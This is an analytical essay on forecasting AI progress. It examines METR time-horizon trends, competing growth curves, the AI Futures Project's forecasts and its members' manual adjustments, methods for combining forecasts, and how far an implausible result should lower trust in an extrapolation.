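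Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR dismissed the saturating curve too quickly. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading AI models, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had claimed it was far in the future.

Much of the disagreement between METR and Ge et al. comes from how they measure errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge et al. fit their S-curve by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, so models with horizons of a few minutes hardly count, and the curve mostly follows the models since late 2024. They acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison unfair and that they have not tested their curves on new data.

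New data soon contradicted the S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about four hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. METR now estimates that model's horizon at 12 hours, and even its lowest alternative estimate, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

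Ge and colleagues put more effort into a second model, which multiplies two S-curves:

horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

In their fit, growth in base ability began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning ability would begin to slow in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. That forecast has also done badly. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon at METR's old doubling time of seven months gives only about 7 hours by July, well below METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is also hard to reconcile with a plateau.

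Their underlying argument doesn't depend on those dates. Several technologies that each follow an S-curve can together produce nearly exponential growth if each new one takes off as the last levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that the product of a fixed set of such curves eventually levels off. Its percentage growth rate can only fall, so a long exponential trend needs a supply of new breakthroughs. Nobody can tell from the horizons alone whether that supply will last.

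### What the weights can be based on

When a forecaster combines several curves, new evidence should change their relative weights like this:

new ratio of weights = old ratio × (probability the first curve gave to the evidence / probability the second gave to it)

If both curves predicted the evidence equally well, their relative probabilities stay the same. The forecast then depends on how probable the forecaster thought each curve was before seeing the data, hence the re-analysis's conclusion that "your priors rule". When the re-analysis tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, the data also barely changed the estimated date of the singularity from what the initial assumptions implied.

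Chance can easily produce a gap of six points, because each score is a sum over thousands of task results, even though the scores are logarithmic and six points correspond to a factor of about 400 (e⁶). These scores also test the trend only weakly. They are usually calculated by leaving out one result at a time, and an AI model's other results already show how able it is, so the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction. Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks, which is a stricter test of the horizons. But their statistical models don't use release dates, so their better scores aren't evidence for any particular trend over time.

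A forecaster can test the trend properly by setting aside the AI models released after a chosen date, fitting each curve to the rest, and scoring its predictions for the models set aside. The re-analysis ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provides a rough test. The linear curve implies a horizon of about 5 hours for that month, which is 1.3 doublings below METR's estimate of 12 hours. The gap is some evidence for the accelerating curves, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 extends down to 5.3 hours, and a single model can be well above a trend that has not changed.

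More data will help forecasters choose between the curves only if METR's tests can measure longer horizons. METR says it has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For November 2027, the quadratic curve predicts a horizon of about 730 hours and the linear curve about 150. METR could easily detect a fivefold difference within the range of its tests, but it calls its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, and that forecasters then couldn't tell steady exponential growth from a climb towards infinity.

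That leaves arguments about what causes the growth. Kokotajlo prefers a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds, but in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* he leaned against treating the speed-up since 2024 as the start of one, because other benchmarks had sped up too and his theory predicts superexponential growth only for time horizons. Like Hilton, he thought a temporary boost from reinforcement learning was a more likely explanation. A forecaster who accepts this should give less weight to curves that project the recent acceleration forward, even if they fit slightly better.

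The same post mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Under this rule, the trend in horizons since 2019 would continue for about seven more years, and the faster trend since 2024 for less than three. The rule is crude, but it gives forecasters a reason to shift weight from the fast curve to slower ones for more distant milestones.

### A mixture of three curves

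In an invented forecast, three curves give bell-shaped distributions of arrival dates. The early curve has a mean of 2029 and a standard deviation of 1 year, the middle one 2033 and 3 years, and the late one 2050 and 8 years. The forecaster gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The probability that the milestone has arrived by date t is:

0.2 × Φ(t − 2029) + 0.6 × Φ((t − 2033) / 3) + 0.2 × Φ((t − 2050) / 8)

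After dropping or down-weighting a curve, the forecaster rescales the remaining weights to sum to one:

| Curves in the forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2028.5 | 2033.0 | 2050.0 | 21.5 years |
| Without the early curve | 2029.6 | 2034.2 | 2052.0 | 22.4 years |
| Late curve at half its weight | 2028.4 | 2032.4 | 2040.9 | 12.5 years |
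| Without the late curve | 2028.3 | 2031.7 | 2036.3 | 8.1 years |
| Middle curve only | 2029.2 | 2033.0 | 2036.8 | 7.7 years |

Dropping the late curve, which has 20% of the weight, moves the median by 1.3 years and the 90th percentile by almost 14. The median moves little because most of the probability is near it, in the early 2030s. The 90th percentile moves much further because there is little probability in the years between the middle curve and the late one. Halving the late curve's weight to 10% is enough to move the 90th percentile by about nine years, and few forecasters could defend choosing one of those weights over the other.

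Dropping only one of the extreme curves biases the forecast. A forecaster who rejects the early curve because it ends in infinity, but keeps the late one because it seems cautious, moves the median from 2033.0 to 2034.2. One who rejects the late curve, a plateau, because progress has not slowed yet, but keeps the early one, moves it to 2031.7. Their medians are two and a half years apart, although they started with the same three curves. Dropping both extreme curves leaves the median at 2033, but makes the range much too narrow if either deserved its weight.

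A saturating curve that never reaches the milestone has an even larger effect on the range. If it gets more than 10% of the weight, the 90th percentile becomes "never". The curve also makes the average date meaningless, so the forecaster has to report a median. As a rough illustration, giving the re-analysis's three rising curves equal weight puts the median date for a 125-year horizon around the end of 2030. Adding the saturating curve as an equal fourth delays the median by about a year and leaves a 25% chance that AI never reaches that horizon.

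An early curve is less risky to keep than a late one, because the forecaster will find out sooner if it is wrong. If the milestone in the invented forecast has not arrived by the start of 2031, the early curve's weight falls from 20% to under 1%, and the late curve's rises to 30%. A forecaster who wrongly dropped the early curve would discover the mistake only when the milestone arrived earlier than expected. Someone preparing for an early arrival therefore has more reason to keep the early curve than someone who only wants an accurate median.

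### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model has a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, which is the ratio r from the discussion of superexponential curves. Setting r to 1 makes the curve exponential. In December 2025, doing so with Kokotajlo's other settings moved the forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. If he also shortened the present doubling time to about four months, the forecast was 2030.

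In the comments on the post, a member of the project compared this setting with others, starting from the web version's initial values. Raising r to 0.99 moved the forecast for the Automated Coder to January 2040, and lengthening the present doubling time to 9.5 months had almost the same effect. Raising the required horizon to the highest value allowed gave an earlier date, July 2038, even with r also set to 0.95.

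METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, reports that changing r alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine r precisely.

The effect depends heavily on the required horizon. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with a first doubling time of four months. It leaves out changes in the pace of research:

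| Required 80% horizon | Wait with r = 0.92 | Wait with r = 1 | Delay from dropping the superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 30 months | 43 months | 13 months |
| 3 work-years | 32 months | 49 months | 17 months |
| 125 work-years | 39 months | 71 months | 32 months |

With a first doubling time of 5.5 months, the delays are 18, 24 and 44 months. Kokotajlo's settings in late 2025 were close to the middle row with the longer doubling time, yet his delay was five years instead of two. This is probably partly because growth in computing power slows in the full model, which lengthens the later doublings. His shorter doubling time and lower requirement in April 2026 should have made his forecast less sensitive to r. Kokotajlo also doubted that he should keep the required horizon fixed when he switched to an exponential, because the switch changes what he means by a horizon of a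 given length.

Kwa's alternative model doesn't include that parameter. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that software efficiency was improving 5-fold a year in January 2026, and that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Although Kwa deliberately left out superexponential growth in capabilities and assumed that AI never automates quite all of the work, the model's median date for 99% automation is still 2032.

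A forecaster can drop the superexponential curve and still get a date in the early 2030s, if AI's help with research speeds up progress enough. Kwa says he doesn't put much weight on the exact dates, which rest on educated guesses about how much AI was already automating. He also thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The late curve describes those two exceptions, so a forecaster who uses Kwa's result for an overall forecast has to estimate how likely they are and add that probability back.

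## How do forecasters override their own models?

Forecasters override a model when they publish a date or probability that differs from its output, usually because they think the model leaves something out. They also influence the result less visibly, by choosing the model's inputs and deciding how much to trust each method. The AI Futures Project is the best-documented case, because its members publish their own forecasts alongside the model's and explain most of the differences. In 2026, one of their adjustments moved a date by a month, and another moved the end of a range by about 15 years.

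### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The project's model needs an estimate of how much effective compute the Automated Coder (AC) requires. Until August 2026, this estimate came from time horizons alone. Lifland and colleagues then added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster gives every method a weight, and the model mixes the resulting distributions in those proportions.

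Time horizons lost influence because of disputes over superexponential growth and over which horizon corresponds to AC. But METR can measure time horizons on a fixed set of tasks, while estimates of the coding speed-up come largely from programmers' own impressions.

For the revenue method, the project fits an exponential curve that relates the leading AI company's yearly revenue to its ECI score. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year of progress. The forecaster guesses a company's revenue when it reaches AC, and the curve gives the matching ECI score. The forecasters already override the measured trend when they choose the inputs. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used 5-fold to 7-fold instead. A hundredfold increase takes 2 years at the measured rate and 2.4 to 2.9 years at the lower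 rates.

The forecasters gave most weight to the coding speed-up, because they found it easier to say what speed-up AC would require, and because its growth looks closer to exponential. A simple version of the method needs only three numbers:

time to AC = D × log₂((speed-up at AC − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

D is the doubling time of the speed-up minus 1. As described earlier, Kokotajlo used 2x for the present, 20x for AC and a doubling time of 5 months. The table changes one of these values at a time:

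| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Wait from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04x | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present speed-up of 4x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Speed-up of 32x at AC | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

METR found speed-ups of 1.04x to 1.2x in a study of programmers, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's April staff survey. Choosing one source over the other moves the forecast date by more than two and a half years, while raising the required speed-up to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. Forecasters who use the speed-up method will therefore disagree mainly about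 how much AI speeds up work now, rather than about the milestone, and better measurements could settle that disagreement.

Kokotajlo overrode his own evidence when he used a doubling time of 5 months instead of the corrected 3.5, which made his forecast six months later. He was partly deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's later estimate for Anthropic is right, deferring to them moved Kokotajlo's date in the wrong direction.

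The full model lets the doubling time change. AI takes over the remaining coding tasks faster as it approaches AC, and it also speeds up research. This helps explain why Kokotajlo's published median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

### The changes made by hand

The three forecasters used the same model in August but entered different inputs and then adjusted the output in different ways. Their final forecasts for AC were:

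| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In effect, he moved ten percentage points from before 2030 to after 2035, which roughly doubled the chance of a very late arrival and left the chance of arrival between those dates at about 20%. The 90th percentile moved from around 2035 to 2050.

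Halstead gave reasons in both directions. He was more optimistic about investment than the model's inputs implied, and early test results suggested that a recent Claude model was as good as human experts at judging which research to pursue. But he worried that poor judgement or unreliable behaviour might limit AI systems' usefulness even as their technical skill grew, and he allowed for unforeseen obstacles. He did not calculate the ten points from these reasons.

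He also changed the takeoff, which here means the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought the model produced too many slow takeoffs because it leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the design of computer hardware. He gave each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. So an eight-year takeoff keeps its length half the time, and otherwise shrinks to five years or two. He also set a six-month minimum for a quarter of the runs, because some research steps may have to happen one after another. Unlike a fixed cap, these random limits make extreme takeoffs less common without ruling them out.

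Lifland also overrode the model in both directions. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his January 2026 median was about 1.5 years later than the model's for AC and 1.5 years earlier for TED-AI, which shortened the gap between the two medians by three years. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

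In August he again lengthened his forecast for AC, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while he forecast 2030. He now thought 2030 looked more accurate. Critics had since found errors in that model, and correcting them moved its dates later, which supports his decision to allow for mistakes before anyone had identified them. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the project had tested the new model more thoroughly.

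Neither date has arrived, so Lifland was judging his old override by his current opinion. Within three months he was expecting an even more capable system in 2027, which made 2030 look too late.

Modellers can overlook shortcuts as well as obstacles, so forecasters who allow for unknown mistakes in a model should usually widen its range of dates at both ends, though more at the late end. They need a further argument to move the median, such as evidence that forecasters overlook obstacles more often than shortcuts.

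### Kokotajlo's three matching answers

Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's output. He made his forecast slightly more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same date for AC, although he had guessed their inputs without calculating what dates they would give. He also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. If events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. He moved his date one month earlier because of this comparison.

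Agreement between methods is good evidence only if their errors are independent. For three methods with the same typical error σ, the error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. With a typical error of two years and no correlation, the average is off by about 1.2 years. With a correlation of 0.8, it is off by 1.9 years, so the extra methods have added almost nothing.

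Kokotajlo's methods probably have highly correlated errors. Each one sets the effective compute that AC requires, but all three rely on the same model to predict when companies will reach that level. If that model underestimates the growth of effective compute, all three dates will be too late. The same person also chose each method's inputs, with the same recent AI models in mind. The comparison with *AI 2027* is not independent either, because Kokotajlo led that work and the coding speed-up is one of the quantities the project uses to judge its pace.

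When several methods give nearly the same date, a forecaster should suspect that they share an input before concluding that they are unusually accurate. If three methods had independent errors of two years, their estimates would fall within six months of each other only about 2% of the time.

METR's study of Anthropic soon tested the model that the three methods shared. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from the study, an outcome to which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a very low probability. The three methods had agreed, but they all relied on a model whose predictions were probably too slow.

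### From April to November

Kokotajlo and colleagues had published medians for AC in April. In November the project switched to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The medians for the two milestones are not directly comparable:

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
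|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | none | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Before METR's study | SAR | about the start of 2029 | not given | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

From April to August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC each became about half a year earlier. Some of that shift may come from a change of definition. Until August, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to account for governments slowing AI down. They then decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically possible.

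The change in November was much larger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. In August, a commenter had pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were not converging, and Lifland replied that he found this somewhat concerning. METR's study brought their forecasts closer together than years of work on the same model had.

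To make the November forecast, the project kept the inputs of its existing model but selected only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by the amount that METR's estimates implied. It compared the result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
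| Growth in the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

Selecting runs by evidence is legitimate and works like truncation, but the result depends on how precisely the forecaster matches the evidence. The 1.7-fold speed-up is not a precise measurement. It assumes that the pace rose about 1.9-fold and that AI caused 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the 80% was a guess. If AI caused half of the increase, the speed-up would be only 1.45-fold.

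A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 96% of a model's runs have a speed-up of 1.2 and the other 4% have one of 1.7. A forecaster who keeps only the runs that match a measurement of 1.7 gives all the weight to the fast group. If the measurement has a standard error of 0.3, the fast runs explain it only 4 times as well as the slow ones:

e^(0.5 × (0.5 / 0.3)²) = 4.0

The weight on the fast runs should then rise from 4% to 14%, not to 100%. With a standard error of 0.2, it should rise to 49%. But these calculations assume the original 4% was sound, and a forecaster who thinks the model was badly wrong has little reason to accept it. A strict filter is justified only if the forecaster trusts the measurement far more than the model. It also makes the forecast depend on a small group of runs whose inputs the forecasters had thought unlikely.

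The forecast also depends on the choice of evidence. When the project also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model predicted SAR later, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in the remaining runs. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also investigated why their model had missed the acceleration, but reached no firm answer.

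Other forecasters adjusted less. thezvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people had started treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also asked why a few points on Anthropic's capability chart had changed so many minds when the companies had been reporting rapid progress for months. Naam thinks the forecasts are too aggressive, because OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show horizons growing much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra wants much more concrete evidence, and quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report "is missing too much".

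### Combining several people's forecasts

Another way to handle an extreme answer is to combine it with other people's. In an invented example, five forecasters estimate the chance that AC arrives within two years. Four of them say 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%. The table shows the combined forecast for three possible answers from the fifth:

| Method | Fifth says 60% | Fifth says 99% | Fifth says 99.9% |
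|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 35% | 35% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trimmed mean | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 24% | 42% | 54% |

The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how extreme the fifth forecaster's answer is. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. To take the geometric mean of odds, a forecaster converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. When the fifth answer goes from 99% to 99.9%, its odds rise from 99 to 999, so this small change adds 12 percentage points to the combined forecast. An answer of exactly 100% would make the combined forecast 100% regardless of the other answers.

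The geometric mean of odds works well when a very confident forecaster has strong evidence that the others lack, but badly when someone types 99.9% without much thought. A median protects against careless answers, but using one would also have meant ignoring a single forecaster who had seen Anthropic's unreleased models.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, fitted a curve to each respondent's answers in its 2023 survey and averaged the curves, so a respondent who expects AI to take centuries still affects the late end of the combined range. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, usually reports the group's median, which hardly changes if a few people give extreme dates. The AI Futures Project averages the distributions from its three methods but does not merge its members' forecasts. Keeping them separate is sensible because the disagreement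 is informative. A reader who saw only Halstead's 90th percentile, the middle of the three forecasts, would not know that the other two were April 2030 and October 2070.

Combining forecasts cannot remove an error that most of the group shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If all these forecasts were pooled, the median would have underestimated progress, and trimming the extremes would have removed some of the better forecasts along with the worst. But 18 months is a short test, and because progress was unusually rapid, it favours anyone who tends to predict early dates.

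Even the average of a forecaster's own results depends on the averaging method. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace when they averaged by category, but individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Kokotajlo estimates that the difference between 60% and 75% moves AC by more than half a year.

### Choosing until the answer looks right

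Because so many choices are defensible, forecasters can reach almost any date without doing anything obviously wrong. Suppose a model has five uncertain settings, each with two reasonable values, one that moves the date six months earlier and one that moves it six months later. A forecaster who picks at random will typically end up about a year from the central date. One who always picks the earlier date, or always the later one, will end up two and a half years from it and could still defend each choice.

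Discarding runs has a similar effect. Halstead's final distribution for AC had a median of January 2029 and gave a 60% chance of arrival by January 2030. If he had discarded the earliest fifth of his runs because they seemed too soon, his median would have moved to January 2030. The project's filter in November was better justified because it tested the runs against an estimate of something that had already happened. When a forecaster removes runs because of the arrival date itself, the resulting change in the forecast only reflects the opinion the forecaster already held.

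The bias can also affect how carefully people look for mistakes. If forecasters check their code only when a date surprises them, they will fix the errors that produce surprising dates and miss the ones that support what they already believed. The remaining errors then all push in the same direction, even if the original errors did not.

Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that they might have unknowingly chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen what the simple speed-up model predicted when he set his own values for the speed-up. During the dispute over the 2025 model, he had also conceded that he probably fitted some inputs to his beliefs to some extent, and that a model with so many adjustable inputs deserves less trust for that reason.

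Unaided judgement is not very stable either. A commenter discussing the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues first placed his own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After considering his numbers more carefully, he found that he was close to Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and remarked that his views were evidently not very stable. A forecaster who overrides a model by a few months could easily change their own answer by more than that a week later.

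The most effective protection is for forecasters to write down the inputs, the weights and the rules for excluding runs before they run the model and see the date it gives. They can also plan for surprises. In August, for example, the project could have recorded how far it would move its forecast if METR found a speed-up of 1.3, 1.7 or 2.5, and how much it would trust each kind of evidence. Forecasters can't anticipate every surprise, and they should fix any real bug they discover afterwards, but readers could tell from the written record which decisions came after the result.

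Forecasters should also publish the model's output beside the adjusted forecast, as the AI Futures Project did in January in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, written after news articles had substantially misreported its forecasts. The post lists its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include manual adjustments, separately from the model's results. It also separates two numbers that people might both call the model's median. One is the date by which half of the simulated futures reach the milestone, and the other is the date the model gives when every input is at its median. These can differ significantly, so a forecaster who compares an adjusted forecast with the wrong one will misjudge the size of the override.

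Publishing a forecast both with and without an adjustment lets readers undo the adjustment if they disagree with it. Someone who saw no reason for the 1.5 years Lifland added in January could subtract them and still use the rest of his work. Explanations are more helpful when they state how much each reason contributed. Halstead's would be easier to check if he had said how many of his ten percentage points were for unreliable AI behaviour and how many for unknown obstacles. Later evidence could then count against one reason without affecting the other.

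## Is an implausible result evidence that the extrapolation is wrong?

An implausible result is evidence against an extrapolation, but usually weaker evidence than it seems. Flawed models give implausible results more often than sound ones do, so such a result should lower a forecaster's trust in the model. How much it should do so depends on how often results that the forecaster finds implausible turn out to be true. Recent AI forecasts have missed in both directions, and the known cases are too few and too selectively remembered to estimate that rate reliably.

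### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the argument for distrust while writing about disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the actual chance has to include the possibility of a mistake:

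P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the total probability of disaster is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

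A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results. AI timeline models depend on more guesswork than most of those papers, so their chance of a serious flaw is probably much higher.

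Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can greatly change an extreme probability. Roodman's fitted growth equation gave a 1 in 10^69 chance that the world economy would never reach infinity. If there is a 10% chance that this is the wrong kind of equation, and a 50% chance that the economy would stay finite in that case, the overall chance of staying finite is about 5%, and the original figure contributes almost nothing to it.

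For moderate probabilities, the correction is tiny when flaws are rare but not when they are common. Suppose a timeline model has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed. The model gives a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, and the forecaster would say 20% without it. The combined figure is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. Halstead made the same change, from 70% to 60%, by hand in August 2026. He also lowered the probability by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which fits the same 20% chance of a flaw if he would have said 40% without the model. He did not calculate his figures this way, but the formula shows what a person would have to believe to agree with him.

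When an extrapolation is flawed, the truth can be more extreme than its result. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they got 15 because their model left out reactions in lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. It is more than a hundred times older. A forecaster who distrusts a model therefore still has to estimate what will happen if it is wrong, and can't just assume the most familiar outcome.

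Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, the model may apply the theory badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that an AI which completes long software tasks can also automate research. The model might be a particular superexponential curve, and the calculation is the code. With invented chances of 95%, 90% and 94% that each is good enough, the whole forecast is sound with probability:

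0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.80

Each part looks fairly safe, yet the forecast has a one-in-five chance of failing somewhere.

### How much one strange result should lower trust

That 0.80 is an estimate made before anyone runs the model. The result is further evidence about whether the model is sound. In an invented example, the forecaster thinks a sound model would give a result this extreme 2% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. After seeing such a result, the chance that the model is sound is:

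(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 0.29

In 1,000 such cases, 800 models are sound and 200 are flawed. Of these, 16 sound models and 40 flawed ones give an extreme result, so 16 of the 56 extreme results come from sound models.

The result is still informative after this large loss of trust. Suppose the model gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within two years, and the forecaster would have said 20% without it. The combined forecast is 0.29 × 90% + 0.71 × 20%, or about 40%, which is twice what it would be if the forecaster discarded the result.

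The answer is very sensitive to the 2%. The next table changes only that number:

| How often a sound model gives such a result | Chance that the model is sound | Chance of the milestone within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9% | 26% |
| 2% | 29% | 40% |
| 5% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 67% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% |

In the bottom row, sound and flawed models give such results equally often, so the result says nothing about the model's quality.

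Forecasters have to guess the values in the first column from how strange the result seems to them. Someone who enters 2% for things that happen 10% of the time will conclude that the model is probably flawed when it is probably sound. The 20% for flawed models is also a guess, and the right figure depends on the type of model. A small error in a curve with a singularity can produce an absurd date, while an error in an average of survey answers rarely moves the average far.

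Checking the model can help more than reconsidering the guess. Suppose an independent reviewer who catches three-quarters of serious flaws finds none in the model. Only 10 of the 40 flawed models with extreme results would pass that review, along with all 16 sound ones, so the chance that the model is sound rises from 29% to 62%. Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove many errors. It works best on calculations, because a reviewer who accepts the same theory as the modeller won't notice that the theory is inadequate.

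### What a sense of absurdity is based on

The argument against relying on implausibility is that people often find a thing absurd only because it is unfamiliar. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, accepts that most things that sound absurd are false, but describes three situations in which the feeling of absurdity misleads. Someone may know the underlying law and be able to calculate, for instance, that a helium balloon will rise even though other objects fall. Someone may have good abstract evidence, such as a set of studies, that contradicts a surface impression. Or the familiar pattern may end within the forecast period. In 1913, for example, Lee de Forest's accusers called it absurd and deliberately misleading to claim that his company would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

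The third situation is the most relevant to long forecasts, and Davidson's 2021 work on explosive economic growth is a good example. If world output grew by 30% a year, it would double in under three years. That sounds absurd when the most recent doubling took 19 years, but a 19-year doubling would have sounded just as absurd before the Industrial Revolution, when output took centuries to double. Davidson's case depends on a mechanism. If AI can do people's work, extra output can again produce extra workers and ideas, which restarts the feedback that ended when richer societies had fewer children. A critic can answer this by arguing that AI will not replace enough human work or that some other input will run short, but not just by pointing out that 30% is a strange number.

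The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, warns about the opposite mistake, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". His example is a forecast that Anthropic will have $2 trillion of revenue in 2030. A baby that doubled its weight every five months would weigh a trillion pounds by age 15. Everyone rightly rejects that extrapolation because they have seen how children grow. They would be just as confident in rejecting a much less extreme result, such as 60 pounds at 15 months. No one has seen enough AI companies grow to know when their growth stops, so the comparison shows that growth can end, but not that Anthropic's growth will end before 2030.

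Yudkowsky adds that no twentieth-century event broke the law of conservation of energy, however odd it would have looked to people in the nineteenth century. (A commenter notes that nuclear reactions fit the law only because physicists later counted mass as energy.) Forecasters can therefore confidently reject a result that conflicts with a well-tested law or a physical limit on power or chips, whether or not it seems strange.

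He also makes the stronger claim that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to call predictions absurd. Commenters objected that he was relying on a very selective sample, predictions that sounded absurd and came true. One recalled a list of predictions from 1900, of which perhaps half were right or nearly right.

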